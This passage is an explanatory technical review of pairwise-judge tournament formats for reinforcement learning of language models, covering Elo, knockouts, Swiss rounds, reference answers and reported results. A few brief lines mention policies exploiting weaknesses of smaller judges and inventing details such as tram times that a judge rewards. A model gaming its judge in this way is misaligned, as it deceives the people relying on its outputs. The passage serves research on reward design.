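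Elo was designed for players who keep their rating from one event to the next. A sampled answer exists for one training step, so all ratings in a group start level and have only a few matches in which to separate. With so few matches, the order in which they are processed can change the ratings. In the first knockout, with K = 32 and starting ratings of 1,000, C and D both finish on 984 if the software processes the matches in the order they were played. If it processes the final first, D finishes about 1.5 points ahead of C. Going through the matches many times reduces this effect, but when the verdicts are consistent, the top answer's expected score never quite reaches 1, so its rating keeps rising until the software stops. The penalty in *Reasoning Arena* prevents this kind of drift.

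### Discarding contradictory verdicts

A win rate counts every verdict equally, even one that contradicts the others. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to remove such verdicts before calculating the reward. When they had judges compare four answers to each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one preference cycle (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A) ranged from 5.0% with GPT-5.2 as the judge to 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. They regard most cycles as random errors.

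Their method uses a fast approximate procedure to look for the ranking of answers that agrees with the most verdicts, then drops the verdicts that conflict with the ranking it finds. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts. In their example, the judge's verdicts on five answers follow the order A to E, except that the judge prefers E to B. That verdict leaves B and C tied with win rates of 50%, and D and E tied at 25%. Dropping it gives A to E rewards of 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, which restores the order.

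The other nine verdicts make it fairly clear which one to distrust here, but nothing does so in the cycle among three itineraries. A, B and C have identical records, so the procedure has to start with one of them arbitrarily. If it starts with A, it discards C's win over A, and the advantages become 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Starting with C would rank C first. The win rate gives all three the same advantage, which is less informative but represents the verdicts more accurately.

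Liu and colleagues simulated comparisons among 8 to 12 answers and found that 85% of the verdicts their method dropped were wrong, compared with about 20% of all verdicts. The simulated errors were independent, but a real judge may produce a cycle because it applies different criteria to different pairs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then discard valid preferences.

They also trained the same model with several conversions, which is the most direct evidence of how much the choice of conversion matters. Qwen3-32B judged the answers during training, and GPT-4.1 scored the trained models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chatbot prompts. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after training with pointwise scores, 51.6 with win rates, 52.0 with Elo, 51.5 with a Plackett-Luce fit (for pairs, the same model as Bradley-Terry) and 52.9 with contradictory verdicts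 removed. The standard deviation across five runs was about 1 for most methods. In a smaller model trained with a different algorithm, Elo scored a point below win rates instead of slightly above, and removing contradictions was again best, at 52.5 against 51.9 for win rates.

Removing contradictions may therefore help a little, but the margins are small. In another set of results for the 14-billion-parameter model, with the same judge prompt and benchmark, all three main tournament methods score about a point lower. They rank in the same order, but that shift is as large as most of the gaps between them. When the judge compares every pair, the formula seems to matter less than using comparisons at all.

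### Combining a tournament with another reward

The scale of a tournament reward has no effect on its own, but it matters once another term is added to the reward. Yang and colleagues add 1 to the reward of every answer in the required format, so a formatting mistake lowers an answer's reward by as much as the difference between the best and worst records in the group. In the first knockout, the rewards were 1, 1/2, 0 and 0. If A breaks the format and the others don't, the totals are 1, 1.5, 1 and 1. A won the tournament but now has the same reward as the itineraries that lost in the first round, and its advantage is −0.58.

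A mixture of win rates and pointwise scores has the same problem, because whichever component varies more within the group will dominate the advantages. For example, a score out of ten that ranges over three points will outweigh a win rate, which can't vary by more than one.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, deal with this by limiting the size of the tournament's contribution. They train agents that repair software, and a test suite scores each attempt 1 for passing or 0 for failing. The policy then judges its own attempts, comparing pairs that had the same outcome. It picks the better attempt in each pair and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong. A penalised Bradley-Terry fit gives stronger preferences more weight.

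The software standardises the fitted strengths, sets those near the average to zero, and recentres and rescales the rest to values q_i between −1 and 1. The final reward for a failed attempt is 0.15 × q_i. In general, failed attempts can gain up to a_0 and passing ones can lose up to a_1. Since a_0 + a_1 must be less than 1, a failed attempt always gets a lower reward than one that passed.

If four failed attempts have evenly spaced strengths, their standardised values are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. Wu and colleagues ignore anything within 0.5 of zero, so the extra rewards are 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. Unlike a strict ranking, this lets the policy learn from the clearest difference while ignoring the doubtful ones.

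The limit of 0.15 keeps the tournament reward from outweighing the test result in a group that contains both passes and failures. When every attempt fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the limit's effect, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A variant that subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts without dividing would give advantages of 0.20, 0, 0 and −0.20.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests, this extra reward raised the average success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 34.7%. Random extra rewards in the same range did not reproduce the gains, so the order of the attempts must have carried some information.

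### From a whole answer to single steps

An agent planning a trip may take dozens of steps as it searches, reads and revises. Only a few of them determine how good the plan is, but GRPO gives every step the same advantage. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's comparisons to identify those few steps. It starts with the seeded knockout, rank-based reward and advantage A_i from *ArenaRL*. In each match, the judge also lists the steps that contributed most to the win.

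Steps that decided a late match count for more, because the opponent had already survived earlier rounds. In a tournament with D rounds, round m has the weight

ω_m = exp(η m/D) / Σ_j exp(η j/D)

where η controls how sharply the weights rise. A step's raw credit is the sum of the weights of the rounds in which the judge listed it. Dividing by the highest credit in the same answer gives g_i^k, a number between 0 and 1 for step k. The advantage of that step is then

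A_i^k = A_i + max(A_i, 0) × g_i^k

Suppose A wins the four-itinerary knockout and η is 1, so the two rounds have weights of 0.38 and 0.62. In the first match, the judge lists two of A's steps, checking a museum's opening hours and regrouping the sights by district. In the final, it lists only the regrouping, so the regrouping has a raw credit of 1 and the check has 0.38. Steps the judge didn't list receive A's overall advantage of 1.34. The check receives 1.85, and the regrouping receives 2.68, twice the overall advantage.

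The formula never lowers an advantage, and it changes nothing in an answer whose advantage is negative. If D's agent also checked the opening hours, that step gets the same penalty as the rest of D's plan. The round weights matter only when an answer has won at least two matches and the judge listed different steps in them. B won only its first match, so any step the judge listed there has the highest credit in B's answer and gets the full doubling, from 0.45 to 0.89, even though that round has a low weight.

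All of this depends on the judge's explanation of its verdict, which is harder to check than the verdict. A judge could choose the better plan but credit the wrong step, and the policy would learn that step twice as strongly.

### What counting wins can guarantee

Counting wins can identify an acceptable answer even when the judge's verdicts between two acceptable answers, or between two unacceptable ones, are arbitrary. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proves this for a system that generates several answers and selects one, without training the policy. Each answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, and at least one is acceptable. The judge compares every pair, and the winner gets a point. If every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer is right, any answer with the most points is acceptable.

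Suppose at least one answer is acceptable and B answers are unacceptable. Every acceptable answer beats all the unacceptable ones, so it has at least B points. Every unacceptable answer loses to all the acceptable ones and can beat at most the other B − 1 unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 points. Therefore, no unacceptable answer can have the top score.

The argument doesn't depend on comparisons between two acceptable answers, so the result holds even if the judge decides them by position or style, or if its choices form a cycle. For example, the cycle among A, B and C does no harm if all three are acceptable and D is not.

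The proof also implies that every acceptable answer has a higher advantage in GRPO than every unacceptable one, because it has more points. That advantage can still be negative. With three acceptable itineraries in a consistent order, C gets −0.45, so training makes an acceptable plan less likely.

Under the same condition, a knockout guarantees only that the winner is acceptable, because only another acceptable answer can eliminate an acceptable one. It can still rank an unacceptable answer above an acceptable one. If A and B are both acceptable and B loses to A in the first round, B gets −0.90, while the unacceptable C beats D and gets 0.30. This is harmless when the system only has to select one answer, but in training, C's positive reward makes the model more likely to produce an unacceptable answer.

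The condition on the judge is demanding because a single error can make a bad answer win. If A is the only acceptable itinerary and the judge wrongly prefers B, then B can finish with three points and A with two. Hanneke and colleagues bound the risk by adding up the chance of such an error over all pairs. With eight answers, if each of the 28 pairs has a 1% chance of both containing one acceptable and one unacceptable answer and being misjudged, the chance of at least one such error is at most 28%. The chance of selecting a bad answer may be much lower, since one error often doesn't change the winner.

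## Tournament formats and what they cost

Comparing every pair in a group of N answers takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16. Doubling the group therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, while the policy writes only twice as many answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a language model trained partly with a pairwise judge, describes training steps of 128 prompts with 16 answers each. Comparing every pair would have taken 15,360 calls to the judge per step.

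A single call to the judge can also take a lot of compute, because the judge has to read both answers. Zhou and colleagues found that two complete reasoning traces can easily exceed 160,000 tokens, so they show the judge only the concise reasoning in the policy's final response. Their main judge is also much larger than the policy, with 685 billion parameters compared to 8 billion.

Comparing all pairs has the advantage that every answer meets the same opponents, and in a group of eight, one wrong verdict changes an answer's win rate by only one seventh. Some recent systems still use this format. For example, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to propose research ideas and compares every idea in the group with every other. Formats that use less compute skip most of the pairs and are designed to preserve as much of the ranking as possible.

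### Knockouts and seeding

In single elimination, the loser of each match drops out. Eight answers need four matches in the first round, two in the second and one in the final, or seven in all. N answers always need N − 1 matches because each match removes one answer.

If the judge makes no errors, the best answer always wins, but the places below it depend on the draw. In a random single-elimination bracket of eight, the second-best answer has a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best in the first round and a 4 in 7 chance of reaching the final. The third-best loses in the first round 2 times in 7, and the fourth-best 3 times in 7.

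Judging errors add to the problem. If the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, the best answer loses in the first round 20% of the time and wins all three matches only about half the time.

Eliminating a strong answer early matters less when a system only has to select one answer. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses single elimination to choose among solutions from a finished model, with several verifiers voting on each match, and reports that losing a strong candidate early was rarely a concern. In training, however, eliminating a good answer early makes the model less likely to produce it again.

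Zhang and colleagues use seeding to reduce this risk. The policy generates one of the N answers by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token, and the others by random sampling. The judge compares each sampled answer with the greedy one, which serves as an anchor. The scores give a preliminary ranking, in which the anchor's score is its average over all its matches. The software then draws up a knockout in which the first seed plays the last, the second plays the second-last, and so on. With eight answers, the seeding and the knockout take seven comparisons each.

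If the seeding is right and the bracket keeps the top seeds apart, the two best answers meet only in the final, the third and fourth best lose in the semifinals, and the weaker half loses in the first round. Seeding mistakes do some harm, but the knockout can still correct them when the misranked answers meet.

A tournament can also stop after the seeding and use the preliminary ranking as the final one. This takes only N − 1 comparisons, but two answers that both clearly beat the anchor may get similar scores even if one is noticeably better. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a similar method that picks the anchor at random from the group. The method compares every other answer with the anchor in both orders, which takes 14 calls for eight answers instead of 56 for all pairs.

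In double elimination, an answer that loses moves to a losers' bracket and drops out only after a second defeat. If the second-best itinerary meets the best in the first round, it can still reach the final by winning the losers' bracket. Seven of the eight answers must lose twice, which takes 14 matches, plus one more if the eventual winner also loses once. That is already as many comparisons as the seeded knockout uses, so Zhang and colleagues drew the double-elimination bracket at random to keep the number of comparisons equal.

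### Repeated knockouts in small groups

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang and colleagues also draw their knockouts at random, but they repeat them and add up the points. The software reshuffles the remaining answers before every round and divides them into groups of two or four, with one judge call per group.

With groups of two, a tournament among eight answers takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls to the judge. With groups of four and two winners per group, it takes three calls. Two reduce the eight answers to four, and the third picks the final two. The larger groups save little reading, because each call includes four long reports instead of two. The judge reads 12 reports in the three calls and 14 in the seven. Comparing all pairs would mean reading 56.

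The number of judge calls in one tournament grows in proportion to the number of answers, because each round has a fixed fraction as many matches as the one before. Running the tournament M times multiplies the number of calls by M. If each match compares two answers, four tournaments among eight answers use 28 calls, the same number as comparing every pair once. With eight answers, repeated tournaments therefore use fewer calls than comparing every pair only if fewer than four tournaments are enough or each match compares more than two answers.

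### Swiss rounds and live matching

The Swiss system ranks many players in a few rounds without eliminating anyone. According to *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026), the Swiss teacher Julius Müller proposed it, and a chess tournament first used it in 1895. For N answers, Zhang and colleagues run about log₂ N rounds of N/2 matches each, pairing answers with equal records. Eight answers therefore take three rounds and 12 matches.

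If the better answer always wins, three rounds rank the best and worst of eight answers correctly, but not necessarily the others. Suppose the answers are numbered from 1, the best, to 8, the worst. The first round pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The second pairs the winners as 1–3 and 5–7, and the losers as 2–4 and 6–8. The third pairs 1–5, 2–3, 6–7 and 4–8. Answer 1 finishes with three wins, answers 2, 5 and 6 with two, answers 3, 4 and 7 with one, and answer 8 with none. Answer 3 lost only to the two best answers, yet it ranks below answers 5 and 6. The Buchholz score can't correct this because it only separates answers with equal wins.

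Live matching in *Reasoning Arena* also lets every solution stay in the tournament. Each new solution is compared with the best, worst and median of the earlier ones, ranked by win rate so far. The median helps to place the new solution between the two ends of the ranking. The second solution has only one possible opponent, the third has two, and each of the other five in a group of eight has three. The group therefore takes at most 1 + 2 + 15 = 18 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The saving starts with the fifth solution, because live matching compares every pair in groups of four or fewer.

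Zhou and colleagues chose this format partly because some solutions take much longer to write than others. The judge can compare the early ones while the policy finishes the rest. When the last solution arrives, it needs three comparisons instead of seven.

The table gives the number of comparisons for each format and, where available, the results of a travel-planning experiment. It counts each comparison once, although Zhang and colleagues judge every pair in both orders.

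| Format | Comparisons | N = 8 | N = 16 | Mean win rate after training, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Anchor only | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Live matching | up to 3N − 6 | 18 | 42 | – |
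| One unseeded knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | – |

### Which format trains the best policy?

The win rates come from *ArenaRL*. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each of five formats and tested it on Open-Travel, a benchmark they built from 250 travel requests. Two judge models compared each plan with a reference plan from a stronger commercial model. The win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the judges preferred the trained model's plan. Before reinforcement learning, the model's win rate was 16.4%.

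All five formats improved the model considerably. Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded elimination is nearly as good as comparing all pairs and takes half as many comparisons. The 0.4-point gap between the two is about one request in 250, which is too small a difference for the benchmark to measure reliably.

The results for the other formats are harder to interpret. Seeded single elimination beat double elimination with the same number of comparisons, but the two differ in both format and seeding. The experiment includes neither an unseeded single elimination nor a seeded double elimination. It suggests that using seven comparisons for seeding works better than using them to give losers a second chance, but it doesn't directly measure how much worse single elimination performs without seeding.

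The averages also depend heavily on one type of request. Open-Travel has five subtasks with 50 requests each, one of which is finding places near a given location. On that subtask, the win rate was 41.3% with the anchor only, 43.0% with the Swiss system, 52.4% with double elimination, 66.3% with all pairs and 69.9% with seeded elimination. On the other four subtasks combined, all five formats averaged between 23.2% and 24.6%, and seeded elimination was the lowest. Almost all of the better formats' advantage therefore comes from 50 search requests. The choice of format may matter for some tasks and hardly at all for others, but these results are weak evidence for a general ranking.

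### Larger groups

The evidence for larger groups is stronger because the gain in win rate, unlike the differences between formats, doesn't depend on a single subtask. With seeded elimination, Zhang and colleagues got a mean win rate of 20.8% with groups of two answers, 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. Going from 8 to 16 raised the win rate from 34.9% to 58.0% on one-day trips and from 16.9% to 32.1% on routes with several stops. Comparisons of transport options and multi-day trips also improved, while the search subtask fell slightly, from 69.9% to 66.1%.

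Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger groups to the greater chance that they contain a very good answer for the policy to learn from. A format that needs few comparisons makes such groups practical. Seeded elimination among 16 answers takes 30 comparisons, only two more than comparing all pairs among eight. The model trained with groups of 16 scored 41.8%, compared with 32.9% for groups of eight.

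The larger groups take more compute overall, however, because the policy has to write twice as many answers. With the same number of prompts per step, each update also uses twice as many answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra training data. For research tasks, where each answer involves many searches and a long report, Zhang and colleagues went back to groups of eight and halved the number of prompts per step to make training more efficient.

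### Judge calls and training time

The number of judge calls is a poor predictor of training time. Yang and colleagues measured both for groups of eight research reports, using knockout tournaments with two reports per match.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 8 | 11.5 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 |
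| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 |

Three tournaments used 25% fewer calls and took 23.5% less time than comparing all pairs. A single tournament took five times as long as pointwise scoring, despite using one fewer call, but each additional tournament added only three to five hours. Something other than the number of calls must account for most of the 48-hour gap between pointwise scoring and one tournament.

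The pointwise figure is an average over five methods, three of which score each rubric item in a separate call. With five to seven items, those three methods need 40 to 56 calls per prompt, more than comparing all pairs.

Several things could explain the gap. A comparison involves two long reports instead of one, and a knockout can't start its second round until the judge has finished the first. But waiting between rounds can't explain why comparing all pairs took 15 hours longer than running four tournaments with the same number of calls, since the judge can compare all pairs at once. The policies may also have learned to write reports of different lengths, which would change how long the reports take to write and read. Zhou and colleagues warn about this effect in their measurements, where a run with pointwise scores had very short steps because its policy wrote much shorter responses.

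Full training runs of *Tournament-GRPO* took between 1,696 and 3,648 GPU-hours, depending on the tournament settings, or about 9 to 19 days on the eight GPUs that Yang and colleagues used. More repeats took longer but did not reliably produce better models.

*Reasoning Arena* also reduces the number of judge calls by using the judge only when the verifier gives all eight solutions the same reward, which happened in 43% to 45% of groups over a training run. Averaged over all groups, it made 12.5 calls per group with all pairs and 7.7 with live matching, compared with 28 for a system that always runs a full tournament.

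Training was faster with tournaments than with the verifier alone. Training with the verifier alone discards these groups, so the policy has to write more solutions to replace them. With tournaments, it had to write only about half as many per step. Steps took 41% less time when the judge compared all pairs, and 27% less with live matching.

Live matching used fewer judge calls than all pairs but took longer per step, probably because the policy trained with it wrote longer solutions. Zhou and colleagues had also given the judge enough computing power to avoid queues, so making fewer calls mainly reduces the amount of hardware the judge needs. The comparison of training speed leaves out that hardware.

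### Pairwise judges in production models

NVIDIA also uses pairwise judging to train models released for general use, according to its technical reports. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the company arranged the 16 answers to each prompt in a circle and compared each answer with the next. This takes 16 comparisons per prompt instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, and reduces the judge calls in a training step from 15,360 to 2,048. Each answer comes first in one comparison and second in the other, so a judge's preference for one position tends to cancel out.

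The judge explains the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and states how strongly it prefers one to the other. The software uses the preference only to break ties between the two scores. An answer's reward is the average of its scores from its two matches, before adjustments for length.

Counting wins would not work well with so few matches. If the four Lisbon itineraries were arranged in a circle in the order A, B, C, D, then B and C would each win one match and lose one, although B is better. The helpfulness scores can separate them, because a good answer that loses to an excellent one can still get a 4. But this requires the judge to use its scale consistently from one call to the next. Pointwise scoring has the same weakness, and tournaments were meant to avoid it. The circle is therefore a compromise, because the judge sees a second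 answer for contrast but the reward still depends on the judge's absolute scores.

For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used the same kind of judge and combined the scores in the same way, but compared all pairs to get a high-quality training signal. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it used a pairwise judge throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning, which also included mathematics, code and other tasks, and again in a separate final stage.

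Judges have also come to take more compute. NVIDIA built the judge for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from the Ultra model because it had seen larger policies exploit the weaknesses of smaller judges. NVIDIA used this judge to train a specialist chat model, and the final model then learned from that specialist and several others.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two changes to this procedure. To reduce the compute each call takes, NVIDIA trained a new version of the judge with a penalty on the length of its reasoning. It also stopped comparing answers in a circle and instead compared each one with a fixed response from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B-it. This still takes one comparison per answer, but all the answers to a prompt now face the same opponent, and that opponent no longer improves along with the policy.

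## Changing opponents and fixed reference answers

A tournament within a group ranks answers that one policy generated at the same training step. The policy changes slightly at each step, so the opponents change too. Comparing every answer with a fixed reference answer makes rewards from different steps comparable. But the policy can improve until all its answers beat the reference, and the comparisons then no longer show which answers are better.

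### Opponents from the same group

The rank-based reward of Zhang and colleagues always averages one half, as does the win rate over all pairs. The current policy generates the greedy answer they use for seeding, so that answer is not a fixed reference either.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang and colleagues don't rely on the reward curve to tell whether training has converged, and their benchmark results show why. In a run with three knockouts per prompt, the benchmark score fell from 52.3 at step 600 to 47.8 at step 1,100. With four knockouts, it rose from 46.3 to 55.0. In both runs, every knockout among eight answers awarded exactly seven points in total, before and after the score changed.

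Rescaling the points lets the average reward change slightly for reasons unrelated to quality. If one answer wins all three knockouts and another never wins a match, the average tournament reward is 0.29. If the verdicts are so erratic that the totals only range from 1 to 5, the average is 0.41. A rising average could therefore mean that the judge has become less consistent, or that more answers are getting the extra point for correct formatting.

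A trait that every answer in the group shares earns no reward or penalty. Suppose a judge always prefers itineraries with exact tram times and otherwise splits its verdicts evenly. If seven of eight itineraries have exact times, each of the seven has a win rate of 4/7 and an advantage of 0.38. The eighth loses every match and has an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight have exact times, the times no longer affect the rewards, even if the policy made them up.

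Good traits that every answer shares also give no advantage. If every plan stays within budget, doing so wins no matches, although a plan that overspends will lose matches if the judge detects it. A shared flaw can persist because the judge has no answer without it for comparison. Training can correct the flaw only if the policy occasionally produces an answer without it and the judge prefers that answer.

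### A random reference from the group

*Writing-Zero*, which trains a model to write creatively, also takes opponents from the current group, but only one at a time. It picks one of the policy's answers at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares the others with it. An answer gets 1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. Jia and colleagues use these numbers directly as advantages, without subtracting the mean or dividing by the standard deviation.

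Averaged over many draws, this reward carries the same information as a win rate. An answer that would beat 12 of the other 15 in a group of 16 has an 80% chance of beating a random reference, so its expected reward is 0.6. The group needs 15 comparisons instead of 120. But in any one step the reward is crude, because all answers that beat the reference get the same reward.

When the reference is unusually strong or weak, nearly every answer gets the same reward. Jia and colleagues worry that the policy could then learn superficial features of the reference that the judge favors. They discard a group of 16 if at least 13 answers have the same reward. With a judge that ordered every pair correctly, they would discard the group whenever the reference was among the best four or the worst three answers, which covers 7 of the 16 possible draws. The method saves judge calls, but the policy can't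 learn from the answers it wrote for discarded groups.

Jia and colleagues first considered using a good answer from an earlier step as the reference, but found that it soon became too weak as the policy improved, although they give no figures. Drawing the reference from the current group keeps the opponent about as strong as the policy, but the average reward stays near zero throughout training. So to track progress, they trained a separate scoring model on their writing test set and found that its scores agreed well with human evaluations.

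On that test set, the policy's score rose from 1.23 to 3.84, while the same starting model reached 2.83 after GRPO training with a pointwise reward model. Jia and colleagues also trained a model that could already write well, and human raters compared its answers with those of other models on 166 prompts. The raters judged it better than its starting point on 47 prompts, worse on 13 and equal on 106. They judged it better than a version trained with pointwise rewards on 28 prompts, worse on 18 and equal on 120, a much less convincing margin. These experiments changed both the judge and the training algorithm, so they don't show how much the random reference contributed.

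### A fixed set of references

*Tournament Style RL* (2026) rewards each new answer for the share of ranked reference answers it beats. It collects these references, which cover a range of quality, before training starts and keeps them fixed throughout. The method produced clearly better results than existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

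With eight fixed references, a policy whose average rises from 2/8 to 5/8 is winning more often against the same opponents. If the judge also stays the same, the two averages are comparable. For a small group, this method requires more judging than a tournament. Comparing eight answers with eight references makes 64 pairs, while comparing the eight answers with each other makes 28. The number of reference pairs grows in proportion to the number of answers, but the number of tournament pairs grows faster, so with 16 answers the totals are 128 and 120.

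The next table shows four itineraries, A to D, at four points in a hypothetical training run. The policy improves throughout, and A is always the best itinerary and D the worst.

| Stage | References beaten by A, B, C, D | Mean reward | Advantages from eight references | Advantages from pairs within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 0.25 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
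| Middle | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 0.63 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Late | 8, 8, 8, 7 | 0.97 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| End | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

Comparisons with the references show the improvement, but B and C always get the same reward because no reference falls between them in quality. Late in the run, only the worst itinerary gets a different reward, and by the end all four get the same one. This loss of signal is called saturation. A wrong verdict matters more near saturation because it may cause the only difference between the rewards in a group. Comparisons within the group still rank all four itineraries at the end, but their average reward is one half at every stage, so it doesn't show the improvement.

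Verifiers saturate in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that groups in which every solution was correct became more common as their policy improved. Their tournament system's lead over training with the verifier alone grew steadily during the run.

With a fixed set of references, a trait shared by the whole group can change the average reward, but the policy doesn't necessarily learn from it. If all four itineraries add exact tram times and each beats two more of the eight references as a result, the mean reward rises by 2/8. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages don't change. Fixed references are therefore better for measuring progress than for correcting habits that the whole group shares.

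### The probability of beating one reference

Instead of counting wins against many references, a system can use the judge's estimated probability that an answer beats a single one. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, do this in a method called Pairwise-RL. They trained a judge at ByteDance on about 262,000 human comparisons to say whether one answer is better than another. For a new answer y and a reference y*, the reward is

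r(y) = ½ × [P(yes | "Is y better than y*?") + P(no | "Is y* better than y?")]

The two questions present the answers in opposite orders. If y and y* are identical, the judge gets the same question twice and the software adds the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the reward is exactly one half. Two losing answers also get different rewards if the judge rates one as a narrower loss.

Probabilities saturate too, but gradually. The judge's probability is approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d measures how strongly it favours the new answer over the reference. When the two are evenly matched, raising d from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.62. When the new answer is already far ahead, raising d from 4 to 4.5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.989, an increase about 17 times smaller.

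Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage. The policy gets little extra reward on prompts where it already wins easily, so training pushes it less to keep exaggerating whatever the judge rewards. This protection depends on the training algorithm. They use PPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO does, so a group with rewards of 0.982 and 0.989 would get the same advantages as one with rewards of 0.50 and 0.62.

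References cause a different problem for PPO, whose second network has to predict the expected reward. An answer's chance of winning depends on its opponent, which the policy doesn't have access to when it writes. When Xu and colleagues gave the second network the reference, results improved by 2 to 3 points in five of six skill areas. However, the version without the reference also learned from a less accurate copy of the judge, which may explain some of the difference.

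A 70-billion-parameter model trained with Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on an internal test, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. It also did better on six of eight public benchmarks and worse on the other two. As in *Writing-Zero*, the judge changed along with the reward. The pairwise judge agreed with human preferences on 69.5% of comparisons similar to its training data, and the pointwise judge on 65.8%, so some of the gain may come from better verdicts.

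### How strong a reference should be

The reference answer, which Xu and colleagues call the "ground truth", comes from the policy's own starting model. They sample n answers from that model and keep the one that a pointwise reward model scores highest. In experiments with a smaller model, the final score was 39.2 with a single random sample, 40.7 with the best of 5, 41.7 with the best of 30 and 41.2 with the best of 50. They attribute the decline at 50 to the reward model, whose highest scores become less reliable as it chooses from more answers.

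Using the worst of 5 samples as the reference also gave a higher final score (40.1) than using a single random sample. Xu and colleagues attribute this to consistency. A random sample may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, so a reward of 0.6 reflects a different quality of answer each time. The worst of 5 is a weaker opponent but a more consistent one. The differences are small, though, and scores for individual skills often move in the opposite direction to the final score. For example, the random sample gave a better coding score than the best of 30.

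Graded probabilities matter when the reference is this strong. If the judge always picks the better answer, a fresh sample from the starting model has only a 1 in 31 chance of beating the best of 30. In 79% of groups of eight (30/38), no answer would beat it, and a reward that recorded only wins and losses would give no signal.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, found that training against references that are too strong can make a model worse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long texts, with rewards of 1 for beating a reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The starting model scored 83.7 on WritingBench, a benchmark for writing. Training raised the score to 87.0 with references from Qwen-Plus and to 86.8 with references from the starting model itself. Training with the best available reference for each prompt lowered it from 83.7 to 82.5.

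Lei and colleagues report that the self-written references saturated quickly, which halted progress, while the strongest references gave too few positive rewards early on. Yet training with the self-written references led to a score only 0.2 points lower than training with those from Qwen-Plus. In this experiment, references the policy could almost never beat did much more harm than ones it soon outgrew. Xu and colleagues could probably use stronger references because theirs came from the starting model and narrow losses still earned some reward.

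### Replacing references during training

*Writing-RL* gives each prompt a series of increasingly good reference answers instead of a single quality level. Before training, the starting model and four stronger models each answer the prompt, and a separate judge ranks the answers by quality. The policy first competes against the lowest-ranked answer. Each time it wins, the next answer in the ranking becomes its opponent for that prompt. After a tie or a loss, the opponent stays the same. Difficult prompts therefore keep easier opponents for longer.

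Lei and colleagues compared this ladder schedule with two alternatives. The average score on three writing benchmarks was 82.2 before training, 83.4 after training without a schedule, 83.8 with the data divided into two fixed levels of difficulty, and 84.5 with the ladder. The scores had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 across repeated runs, so the ladder probably helped, but its lead was smaller over the two fixed levels (0.7 points) than over training without a schedule (1.1 points).

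A single win moves a prompt up the ladder, and nothing moves it back down. A policy with a 10% chance of beating a reference will get past it after ten attempts on average, even if it doesn't improve. Lei and colleagues make lucky wins less likely by always showing the reference first, because their judge tends to favour the first answer. This also avoids judging each pair in both orders, but a reward below one half no longer means that the policy's answer is worse than the reference.

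Replacing references also makes the reward curve hard to interpret. Suppose the policy wins 70% of its comparisons with the old references and would win 40% with the new ones. As more prompts switch to the new references, the average reward falls from 0.70 to 0.40, although the policy hasn't changed. If the policy were improving at the same time, the curve might stay flat.

A developer can restore a common scale by comparing the old references with the new ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 70% puts the policy 0.85 above the old references in log-odds, and a win rate of 40% puts it 0.41 below the new ones. The new references are then about 1.25 stronger than the old ones and should beat them 78% of the time. If they win only half of those comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model's single measure of strength can't describe the change. The judge may, for example, be applying different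 criteria to the policy's answers than to the references.

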